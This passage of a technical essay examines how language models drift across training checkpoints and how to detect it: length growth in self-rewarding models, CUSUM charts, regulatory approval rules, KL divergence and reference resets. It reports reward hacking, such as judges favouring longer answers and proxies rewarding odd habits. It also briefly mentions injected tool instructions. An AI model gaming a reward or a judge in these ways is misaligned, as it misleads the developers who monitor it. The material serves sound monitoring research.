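Finally, the raters may change. People who have used the latest model for months may come to regard its manner as normal and judge the next version against it. A judge model changes if developers retrain it along with the model it judges. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model scored answers and also judged its own scoring. After one round of training, when choosing between two of its own judgements, it nearly always picked the one that gave the higher score. If a later model scores higher than an earlier one under such a judge, the only reason may be that the judge has become more generous.

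### Longer answers in self-rewarding models

In one well-documented experiment, a habit grew while each version of the model beat the last. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own assessments. The first version, M1, learned from examples written by people. It then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and marked them out of five. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, then trained M1 to favour its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones, producing M2. Repeating the process with M2's own answers and marks produced M3. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, but here too the model trains on its own scored output.

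GPT-4 compared successive versions on 256 prompts, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order of the answers. M2 beat M1 by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. Answers became 42% longer from M1 to M2 and another 64% longer from M2 to M3, so M3's were 2.3 times as long as M1's. Within each round, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare the new checkpoint's answers with the previous one's to decide when to stop.

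Measuring length revealed the growth in answer length, which a head-to-head comparison with the starting point would not have exposed. When Yuan and colleagues compared M3 with a baseline trained only on human examples, M3 won by 62.5% to 9.8%, a wider margin than M2's. The researchers' own blind ratings on 50 prompts showed the same pattern. The longer answers may well have been better, but judges tend to favour length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and a win rate alone can't separate the two explanations.

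Their benchmark results show a less obvious decline. M1, M2 and M3 scored 57.5%, 54.5% and 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 35.5%, 33.1% and 31.9% on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as roughly similar to the baselines, and neither score fell by more than three points from one model to the next. Over the two rounds, however, the scores fell by 4.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 3.6 on Natural Questions.

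Later work confirmed that length was a problem for this kind of training. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), win rate and length rose together over three rounds of training without a length penalty. By the third round, the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long, was 12%, far below the ordinary win rate. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also reports excessive verbosity without length control. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round, though the researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed.

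Newer methods include some protection against favouring longer answers. *SERL* (2025), for example, counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives extra reward to shorter winners. The problem persists without such controls. Umer and colleagues ran two iterative methods for three rounds with a reward model that scores several aspects of quality. The methods beat ordinary DPO on the plain win rate (42% to 48% against 38%), but their answers were 30% to 77% longer, and they did worse on the length-controlled measure (36% to 39% against 40%).

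Controlling length may shift the problem to other behaviours. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice scores did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

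Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers, including a win rate, can show whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another. They recommend examining the trained model's own answers and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside the usual scores. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to distinguish removal from replacement.

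### Tests that add up small changes

Once a developer has counted a behaviour at every checkpoint, a trend test can use all the counts together. With n responses per checkpoint and x_t cases at checkpoint t, the usual version, the Cochran–Armitage test, calculates

Z = Σ (t − t̄) x_t / √[ n p̄ (1 − p̄) Σ (t − t̄)² ],

where t̄ is the average checkpoint number and p̄ the overall behaviour rate. Early cases count against a rise and late cases count towards it. If the rate is constant they roughly cancel, and Z stays within 1.96 of zero about 95% of the time. In the running example, with 500 responses at each of checkpoints 0 to 12, the test would detect the rise about 85% of the time. The rate is then 0.9%, and the last two checkpoints have expected counts of 3.7 and 4.4, which nobody could tell apart on their own.

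The trend test suits a finished run or an analysis planned for a particular checkpoint. To watch a run as it happens, a developer can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. The chart keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen level. Here μ₀ is the number of cases to expect if nothing has changed, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. When fewer than μ₀ + k cases appear, the total falls, but never below zero, so a long quiet period earns no credit against a later rise. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives this formula and notes that machine-learning researchers know an equivalent procedure as the Page–Hinkley test.

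In the running example, 500 responses from the starting model should contain half a case on average, so μ₀ = 0.5. We set k = 1 and the alarm level to 5, so each checkpoint adds its count minus 1.5 to the total. If every count equalled its expected value, the total would stay at zero until checkpoint 6 and then climb.

| Checkpoint | Behaviour rate | Expected cases in 500 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
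| 6 | 0.30% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.36% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.43% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.51% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.62% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 0.74% | 3.7 | 5.8 |

The alarm comes at checkpoint 11, when the rate is 0.74%. In an actual run, counts are whole numbers and vary by chance, so the alarm might come a few checkpoints earlier or later.

The chart catches the drift partly because it compares every checkpoint with a fixed baseline, the starting model's rate, and partly because it combines results across checkpoints. A rule that judged each checkpoint's count separately, and gave false alarms about as rarely, would need six cases in one sample to raise an alarm. The expected count doesn't reach six until checkpoint 14, when the rate is 1.3%. According to the documentation for SAS statistical software, a cumulative chart is more efficient than a conventional (Shewhart) chart at detecting shifts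 of between half and two standard deviations, because it uses every sample so far instead of judging each one alone. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, a set of lecture notes by Maghsoodloo (2013), describes detecting gradual shifts as the method's main use.

Lowering the allowance or the alarm level catches drift sooner but raises more false alarms. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains how to settle it using average run lengths. An average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm, and it is calculated both for a process that is behaving normally and for one that has gone wrong. For the chart above, if the rate stays at 0.1%, a false alarm should come about once in 50,000 checkpoints.

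That figure depends heavily on knowing the starting rate. If the starting model's true rate were 0.2% and the developer had set μ₀ assuming 0.1%, false alarms would come about every 270 checkpoints. A sample of 500 responses is too small to distinguish these rates, since it would contain on average one case at 0.2% and half a case at 0.1%. A developer should therefore sample the starting model much more heavily than any later checkpoint. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, similarly used four years of records to establish the normal rate of low Apgar scores, a sign of poor condition soon after birth, and then monitored the fifth year. They set their chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds, slightly more than two checkpoints' growth in the running example.

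*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) has already applied such methods to checkpoints, which it saved while pretraining a language model. It tested each checkpoint on 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences per category, then searched the results for change points with CUSUM and similar tools. But alarm levels may not carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for drift within long conversations, using rules developed on GPT-4o-mini. On two other models, a CUSUM rule caught only 6 and 1 of 18 drifting conversations. A simpler threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 stable ones. Drift within a conversation differs from drift over a training run, but this result is a good reason to calibrate the chart separately for each model and behaviour.

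### False alarms from repeated tests

If a developer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 5%. Forty independent tests of an unchanged model would produce two false alarms on average, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Tests against the same sample from the starting model are not independent. If that sample contains unusually few cases of the behaviour, every later checkpoint looks worse. Trend tests repeated after each checkpoint are not independent either, because each reuses most of the earlier data.

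A developer who tests 100 behaviours at each of 40 checkpoints runs 4,000 tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about 200 would be false alarms if no behaviour had changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test.

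Correcting for 4,000 tests means each must meet a threshold of 0.00125%, which raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to about 4.37 and the required sample about three and a half times. Comparing checkpoint 20 with the starting model would then take roughly 770 responses from each, which is still manageable, but comparing it with checkpoint 19 would take about 50,000. A cumulative chart already accounts for repeated testing, because its average run length counts every checkpoint. If each chart averaged one false alarm per 50,000 checkpoints, 100 charts over 40 checkpoints would have about an 8% chance of raising any false alarm, provided that each had an accurate baseline.

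If someone notices a habit by chance and only then decides to test for it, no statistical correction can fully account for how the habit was chosen. The OpenAI researcher who suggested "goblin" had already seen the word a few times, and some word will always happen to be more frequent in a given batch of answers. The remedy is to use the first batch only to form the hypothesis, then count the word again in fresh responses from the same checkpoints.

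### Locating a sudden break

Comparison with the previous checkpoint is still useful for finding when an abrupt change happened. If a faulty batch of training data raises the frequency of a habit from 1% to 10% of responses between two checkpoints, about 100 responses from each are enough to detect the jump. Every later checkpoint will also differ from the starting model, so comparisons with the starting model show that something has changed but not between which checkpoints. By comparing neighbouring checkpoints, the developer can find which stretch of training to investigate, and perhaps which checkpoint to return to. This comparison suits changes like GPT-4o's flattery, which became obvious with a single release.

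A cumulative chart also gives a rough date for the start of a change, which is the last checkpoint where the total was zero. In the table above, that is checkpoint 6, although the habit had been growing at the same relative rate since the first update. When growth is gradual, no single batch causes it, so a developer who looked for the cause just after checkpoint 6 would find nothing unusual.

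## Simulated approval rules that compare with the last version, the first or all of them

A developer who has measured a new version must still decide whether to keep it. Regulators make the same decision about drugs and, more recently, about medical software. Statisticians have simulated what happens when a regulator applies one approval rule to a long series of candidates.

### Non-inferiority trials and bio-creep

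When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be safer or easier to take, in which case it need not work better. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) describes the usual test. Let C be the effect of the existing drug, T the effect of the new one, and M the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss regulators will accept. The trial must rule out a difference C − T as large as M.

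Bio-creep can occur when the new drug becomes the comparator for the next trial. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a drug that cures 70% of patients could be replaced by one that cures 61%, and that one by another that cures 52%. In principle, this can continue until the accepted drug is no better than a placebo. D'Agostino and his co-authors thought this was a real possibility but easy to address by always comparing with the best available drug. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials.

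A narrower margin also slows the decline, but it makes trials larger. D'Agostino and colleagues calculate that if both drugs cure an infection 70% of the time, cutting the margin from 15 percentage points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of drug trials to estimate how often bio-creep occurs, running 1,000 chains for each combination of settings. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of a useful drug. In each of ten further trials, a new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the current standard, which was normally the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. When each drug's effect stayed constant, bio-creep was rare. A drug with little or no benefit was approved in at most 6% of chains, and in most settings in fewer than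 1%. Choosing the comparator that gave a useless drug its best chance of approval made little difference.

Bio-creep became more common when the patient population changed between trials. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, and an ineffective drug was approved in up to 16% of chains. Larger trials also reduced bio-creep less than they did when the population stayed the same.

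The source of new drugs mattered too. They first came from a fixed pool, so a weak standard was likely to be compared with a stronger drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson then made the new drugs slightly weaker, on average, than the current standard. In one setting, with the share of responsive patients still falling, this change raised the percentage of chains with an ineffective approval from 0% to 23%. Fine-tuning looks more like the second setup, because training builds each checkpoint from the one before and any loss carries over.

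### Approval policies for medical software

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of machine-learning medical software release updates under a protocol agreed in advance, without a separate review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several possible protocols. Their study is the most direct test of which earlier version an update should be compared with.

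The software in the study was a classifier that decides whether a patient has a condition. The two endpoints were sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the classifier clears. An update is acceptable if neither endpoint is worse by more than a margin ε, set at 0.05, and at least one is better.

The last-model rule requires evidence that an update is acceptable compared with the most recently approved model. The first-model rule requires the same evidence, but compares the update with the original model. The all-models rule requires an update to pass against every model approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure.

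The all-models rule also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 time points to at most 0.2. An approval counts as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. Testing a proposal uses part of the 0.2, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window.

If the test results are correct, the all-models rule also caps the total loss. On each endpoint, a new model can score at most ε = 0.05 below any approved old model, so neither endpoint can fall more than 0.05 below its best approved value. The last-model rule has no such cap. Updates could alternate between losing nearly ε of sensitivity for a tiny gain in specificity and doing the reverse, so after K approvals each endpoint could have fallen by nearly Kε/2.

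### When every update is slightly worse

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a milder version of this alternation, in which each proposal lowered one endpoint by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 0.80. The first update moves them to 0.775 and 0.8125, and the second moves both to 0.7875. Each update is acceptable compared with the model it replaces, but after two updates the model is worse than the original on both endpoints.

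The simulation ran for 200 time points, and the researchers repeated it 50 times. The table gives the averages.

| Comparison | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last approved model | 8.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| First model | 1.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| All earlier approved models | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
| None (never update) | 0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

Under the last-model rule, both endpoints fell by about 0.07, more than the rule allowed in any single update. The number of new patients per time point grew from 200 to nearly 2,200 during the simulation, but more data would not have prevented the decline, because a more precise test would only have confirmed that each small trade-off was acceptable.

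The researchers designed these proposals to produce bio-creep, so the result shows that a last-model rule can fail but doesn't measure how often it would fail with ordinary updates.

In the running example, if a developer treats the habit as an endpoint with a margin of 5 percentage points, the habit never causes the last-model rule to reject a checkpoint, because its rate rises by at most 4.6 points between neighbouring checkpoints. As long as some other endpoint improves each time, all 40 checkpoints pass and the habit reaches 60% of responses. Ignoring sampling error, the first-model rule rejects checkpoint 22, where the rate is 5.2%. The all-models rule rejects the same checkpoint, since the starting model has the lowest rate in the run.

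### When updates improve and then get worse

In another simulation, comparing only with the first model did worse than the other two rules. The proposals improved over the first 15 of 100 time points, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten. The first-model rule finished with sensitivity and specificity of 0.749, compared with 0.801 for the last-model rule and 0.799 for the all-models rule.

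The original model in this simulation was poor, with both endpoints at about 0.70. Once the approved model had reached 0.80, a proposal at 0.75 was clearly worse, but it still passed the first-model rule because it beat the original. That rule approved about 42 updates, while the last-model rule approved fewer than three. The first-model rule still did better than never updating, but it allowed later updates to undo much of the earlier improvement.

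The last-model rule probably did well because the proposed updates improved or worsened both endpoints together. An update that worsens both fails the requirement to improve at least one, however small the loss. In the earlier simulation, every proposed update improved at least one endpoint and so met this requirement.

A training run could lose its gains in the same way. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes in 20% of test conversations at the start, 8% at checkpoint 15 and 18% at checkpoint 40. Checkpoint 40 looks slightly better than the starting model. It also looks unchanged from checkpoint 39, because the rate has risen by only 0.4 points per checkpoint since checkpoint 15. Only a comparison with checkpoint 15 or one of its neighbours shows that the model has lost most of the improvement. This is the main argument for comparing with several earlier versions, including the best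 so far on each behaviour.

Extra comparisons of behaviour rates need few extra responses. A starting model and 40 later checkpoints make 820 possible pairs, but the developer can sample each model once on the same probe set (a fixed collection of test prompts) and reuse the counts. The lowest of many measured rates will often be low partly by luck, so that checkpoint is worth sampling again before the developer treats it as the standard. Head-to-head comparisons take more work, because a judge has to assess each pair of models separately.

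Drug researchers have made a similar change to trials that look for the shortest effective course of treatment. If they test one shorter course at a time and compare each with the last one that succeeded, the cure rate can gradually fall. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the durations in one trial and fitting a curve to the results.

### Slower approval and changing populations

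Stricter rules delay good updates as well as bad ones. In one of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, every proposal was four percentage points better than the current model on both endpoints. Under every rule, the model ended at about 0.80 after 20 time points, but it improved at different speeds. Average specificity over the run was 0.753 under the all-models rule, 0.770 under the last-model rule and 0.790 with automatic approval of every update.

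Part of this delay comes from requiring any evidence at all. When the simulated developer retrained a model on a growing set of patient data, average specificity was 0.928 with automatic approval, 0.879 under the last-model rule and 0.858 under the all-models rule. Requiring updates to pass the last-model rule therefore lowered specificity by about five percentage points, and switching to the all-models rule lowered it by about two more.

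The all-models rule also assumes that the patients stay broadly the same. To test this, Feng and colleagues made performance rise and fall in cycles, with every proposal worse on average than the current model. The rule rejected nearly all the proposals when their cycles matched the current model's. When the cycles were half a period apart, a bad proposal could look better for a while and be approved, and the rule finished with a specificity of 0.632, against 0.772 for never updating. That 14-point gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole run, it was only 2.4 points (0.687 against 0.711).

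Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, looked for a policy that could cope with such changes. None of four fixed strategies did best in every simulation. Repeated statistical tests worked well while the population was stable but poorly when it shifted just after each approval. Feng's alternative gives more weight to strategies that have recently performed well, and lets the software decline to predict for a fixed penalty. With 12 strategies to choose from, it matched or beat the best of the four in every simulation.

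A language model developer who has kept the starting model can run it on today's prompts and have today's judge score its answers alongside the new model's, whereas a drug company usually cannot repeat an old placebo trial with today's patients. Reusing old scores from an old judge would bring back the problem of a changing population.

### Applying the rules to language models

The approval rules apply most directly to a series of releases, such as the GPT models that mentioned goblins. Within a training run, nobody normally approves each checkpoint, and training continues from the latest one regardless of its test results. A developer could still use the same comparisons to decide when to stop a run or which checkpoint to return to.

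The acceptability rule would have to change, though. Requiring one endpoint to improve is a meaningful constraint when there are two, but nearly any update will improve at least one of 100 measured behaviours. An update that improves one behaviour and makes the other 99 slightly worse could pass.

A margin of five percentage points is also very loose for a rare habit. In the running example, it allows the habit to rise to about 50 times its starting rate. A developer could instead set a relative limit, such as a doubling of the odds, which the habit exceeds at checkpoint 4. Detecting that change would take about 21,000 responses from each model, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

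Reusing the probe set can also lead to overfitting if developers adjust training in response to the results. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who proposed 50 updates and tested them all on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Without a correction for repeated testing, the developer approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Every test compared the update with the original model, so using a fixed baseline did not prevent overfitting to the test cases.

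The corrected procedures kept the chance of any bad approval to about 10%. Under them, the developer learned only whether each update had passed, which left less information to exploit. In a second simulation, a simple Bonferroni correction approved only about two of 15 mostly good updates, while procedures that accounted for the similarity between updates approved about five. Those procedures may suit neighbouring checkpoints, which are very similar, but nobody in these studies tried them on language models.

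The simulated regulator knew both endpoints in advance, which is the hardest difference to overcome. Sensitivity and specificity cover every kind of mistake a yes-or-no classifier can make, but no list covers everything a language model might start doing. All three rules would miss a habit like the goblins until someone thought to count it.

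## Measuring distance from the starting model

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to whole responses, so it can reflect any change in what a model writes, without a list of behaviours to check. Programs that train with a KL penalty usually log it already, though not always as a distance from the starting model.

### Estimating KL from sampled responses

KL(new‖start) can't be computed directly because its definition sums over every possible response. But it is an average over the new model's responses, so the developer can estimate it from a sample. For each response sampled from the new checkpoint, the developer adds up the log-probabilities that the checkpoint gave to the response's tokens, does the same with the starting model, and subtracts the second total from the first. The mean difference over many responses is the estimate.

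Suppose a habit has risen from 0.1% to 5% of responses and nothing else has changed. A response with the habit contributes ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9 nats, and one without it contributes −0.05. The true divergence is 0.148 nats, and an estimate from 500 responses has a standard error of about 0.039.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives a steadier formula that many training programs use, r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the response divided by the new model's. Over the new model's responses, r averages 1, so adding r − 1 to −ln r does not change the expected result. It also keeps each term from being negative, and in this example it cuts the standard error to about 0.029.

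The steadier formula is safe for measurement but less safe for training. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on the author's own runs, that using it in the training loss gives a biased gradient. The penalty can then restrain the model much less than expected from its coefficient, so a developer should measure the distance rather than infer it from the coefficient.

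The two models also need to run on the same software. When Verma switched one model to a compressed 8-bit cache, which saves memory during generation, its responses diverged from the uncompressed version's by 7.61 nats and about 40% of tokens differed, even though the weights were unchanged. That divergence is more than twice the distance the habit accounts for in the whole running example.

KL from the starting model also depends on response length, because the per-token differences between the two models add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer and 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives this as a reason why training on long reasoning traces is a natural source of broad drift. KL per response can rise merely because a model writes more, so a log should report KL per token as well.

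### Which model comes first

KL(new‖start) weights each response by how often the new model produces it, while KL(start‖new) weights it by how often the starting model does. Papers often call the first "reverse" KL and the second "forward" KL. The two values can differ greatly when a behaviour is rare in one of the models.

| Change in behaviour rate | KL(new‖start) | KL(start‖new) |
|---|---|---|
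| 0.1% to 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% to 60% | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 5% to 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5% to 0.001% | 0.05 | 0.38 |

KL(new‖start) is therefore better for detecting a habit that has appeared, and KL(start‖new) for detecting one that has disappeared. If a model used to admit uncertainty in 5% of its answers and now almost never does, KL(new‖start) stays near 0.05 nats, while KL(start‖new) keeps growing as the rate approaches zero.

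KL(start‖new) also takes less compute to track. The developer can sample the starting model once and score the same responses with every checkpoint, whereas KL(new‖start) needs fresh responses from each checkpoint. But if a habit appears in only 0.1% of the starting model's responses, a sample of 500 would probably contain no case of it. The habit's growth would then show up only as a slight fall in the probability that later checkpoints give to the sampled responses.

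When two models are close, the divergence between them is nearly the same in both directions. *RAISED* (2026) trained a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools, and reports divergences from the starting model of 0.0016 and 0.0017 in the two directions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples moved the model further. On one set of seven harmless tool-use tasks, the supervised model completed none, while the starting model and the RAISED model completed all seven. These tasks were chosen to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how often it happens.

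### Training prompts and neutral prompts

A program that logs KL during training usually measures it on the training prompts, because it already has responses to them. This shows how far the model has moved on prompts where the reward applied, but it is weak evidence of how far the model has moved on other prompts. Habits can spread to those prompts too, as the goblin habit apparently did.

Verma recommends a second measurement on neutral prompts, which are unrelated to the training task. The developer chooses a small, fixed batch before the run, keeps the decoding settings constant and computes forward KL from the starting model every 25 to 50 steps. Anyone reporting the result should give the number, source and length of the prompts, and compare two runs only at the same step. Verma's full set of probes, which also tracks the model's internal activity, adds about 9% overhead to a run.

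The advice is sensible, but it rests on one author's experience with two eight-GPU machines, mostly training Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. The handbook's main comparisons between training methods use benchmark scores and the direction in which internal activity moved. They do not test whether neutral-prompt KL predicts harm, and Verma cautions that a higher value means only "more changed", not better or worse.

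A distance measure can miss serious damage, as one of the handbook's results shows. Full fine-tuning on mathematics cut a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. A KL measure computed on the model's attention patterns, which are internal weightings of earlier tokens, did not reveal the loss. A KL over responses instead might have done better, but only if the probe used the reasoning mode, because Verma notes that the same checkpoint can look fine when it answers without long reasoning.

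Reporting divergence separately for each kind of neutral prompt would show where a model has moved, which a single average over all of them would hide. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters with the instruction-following models they came from, using prompts about ethics, toxicity and questions that a model should decline to answer. The divergences ranged from single digits to hundreds of nats.

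### How small steps add up

Let δ be a small change in a model's weights. The KL divergence it causes is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each weight. No term proportional to δ appears, because KL is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Doubling a small change therefore quadruples the divergence.

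Suppose each of n updates produces a divergence of ε nats from the previous version of the model. If every update pushes in the same direction, the total change is n times as large as one step. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the divergence from the starting model is about n²ε. If the updates point in random, unrelated directions, they partly cancel, as in a random walk, and the divergence averages about nε. A hundred steps of 0.001 nats would give about 10 nats in the first case and 0.1 in the second, although the logged step sizes would be the same in both.

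A persistent reward moves the model in the same direction at every update, while noise from batch to batch moves it in all directions. Comparing the total divergence from the starting model with the sum of the individual steps could therefore help distinguish steady drift from wandering.

The formula is a local approximation that assumes F stays the same. That assumption fails once the model has changed much, and 10 nats is far outside the range where the formula is reliable. In the running example, the first step is about 0.00002 nats and the largest about 0.0041, because the same increase in odds affects more responses once the habit is common. Over 40 steps, n²ε gives 0.03 nats with the first figure and 6.6 with the second, while the true total is 3.4. That total is still far more than the sum of the 40 separate steps, which is 0.055 nats, so the warning is right in direction even though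 the formula's estimates are inaccurate.

Common training algorithms limit how far the model moves in each round of training, but not how far it moves in total. PPO and GRPO compare the model being updated with the one that generated the current batch. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the algorithm stops encouraging a well-scored response once its probability reaches 1.4 times the old value, and stops discouraging a poorly scored one once its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. The updated model then generates the next batch, and the same limits apply relative to its probabilities. Forty rounds at the upper limit would multiply a very rare response's probability by about 700,000. The habit in the running example grows by a factor of 1.2 per checkpoint, so this limit would never slow it, even if there were only one round between checkpoints.

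### Reference resets

A KL penalty measured from the starting model limits total drift, but it also slows learning, so some developers move the reference model during training.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA did this in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight successive runs. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 nats lowered the training objective by only 0.01 points. They still found that the KL penalty could dominate the objective late in training and shrink the updates. To fix this, they used a hard reset, which reset the reference model and cleared the optimiser's memory of earlier updates.

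Training then continued to improve the validation scores. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but the data, the reward and other settings also changed between runs, so the gains can't be attributed to the resets alone. The researchers reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped rising. In some cases the plateau came with a sudden jump in KL, and a reset at that point returns the measured KL to zero just after a warning sign has appeared.

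In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reset the reference model at fixed intervals instead. They trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two others gained 8 and 16 points, and the fourth lost half a point. On general instruction-following, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty at one model size and slightly worse at two.

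Their explanation is that long training between resets leads the model to flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely alter the reward. The reward model tended to be more accurate in these regions. In theory, the best model after i rounds of resets is the same as the best model under a fixed penalty i times weaker, which matches the earlier result that repeated small updates equal one large one. But when they varied the strength of the fixed penalty for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the summarising task, no setting did as well as resets, so how training reaches the optimum seems to matter, at least in that case.

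Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They define a model's response coverage as the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible response. They construct a problem where the starting model needs at most six attempts, yet a basic policy-gradient algorithm makes the best response exponentially rare before it recovers. Average reward rises throughout because other fairly good responses crowd out the best one.

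A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve a lot pulls it back only after the damage is done. Resetting the reference to the current model allows a strong penalty, because the model needs to improve only a little between resets. Huang and colleagues prove that such methods reach the optimum efficiently in simplified models, where training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

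This is a good argument for using resets to maximise reward, and it may make them more common. But the optimum it refers to is the optimum of whatever reward the training uses. If that reward is a proxy that favours goblins, resets help the model reach the proxy's optimum.

The logged KL returns to zero after each reset. We can infer that its peaks show how far the model moved between resets, not how far it is from the starting model. The table shows this for the running example, with a reset after every tenth checkpoint.

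| Checkpoint | Behaviour rate | KL from current reference, just before reset | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 3.7% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 19% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.39 | 3.4 |

Adding up the peaks doesn't help, since they come to only 0.61 nats. The developer has to keep the starting model and use it to score responses from later checkpoints, whatever reference the training uses. Ackermann and colleagues did this when they plotted their results against KL from the starting model. Verma warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means" and prefers to keep it fixed, although the same chapter's summary recommends refreshing it about every 100 steps.

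Training a new release from the previous one similarly resets the baseline. Keeping an early release as an additional comparison would reveal drift that continues across several releases.

### Language drift with no upper limit

Some researchers measure distance from human language instead of from the starting model. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study why reasoning models develop odd wording in the chains of thought they write before answering. One of their models, for example, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They define language drift as the average of KL(human‖model) over prompts, where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute that distribution, but it can still be used in theorems.

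Their first theorem concerns reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. They prove that language drift has no upper limit across all possible sequences of checkpoints in which expected reward never falls, since the reasoning can change arbitrarily while the answers stay as good as before.

According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit on how far it can move a model from its starting point. The training examples include the reasoning as well as the answer, and the theorem considers sequences in which the model's average fit to those examples never gets worse. The proof assumes that every text has some chance of appearing among the examples. Making any text almost impossible would therefore worsen the model's fit, which limits how far the model can move.

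Reinforcement learning therefore "permits" unbounded drift only in the sense that the reward does not rule it out. The first theorem covers many sequences that no training algorithm would produce, and it does not give the rate at which a real run would drift. Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning does not in itself cause drift, and that a supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement run on the same task. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

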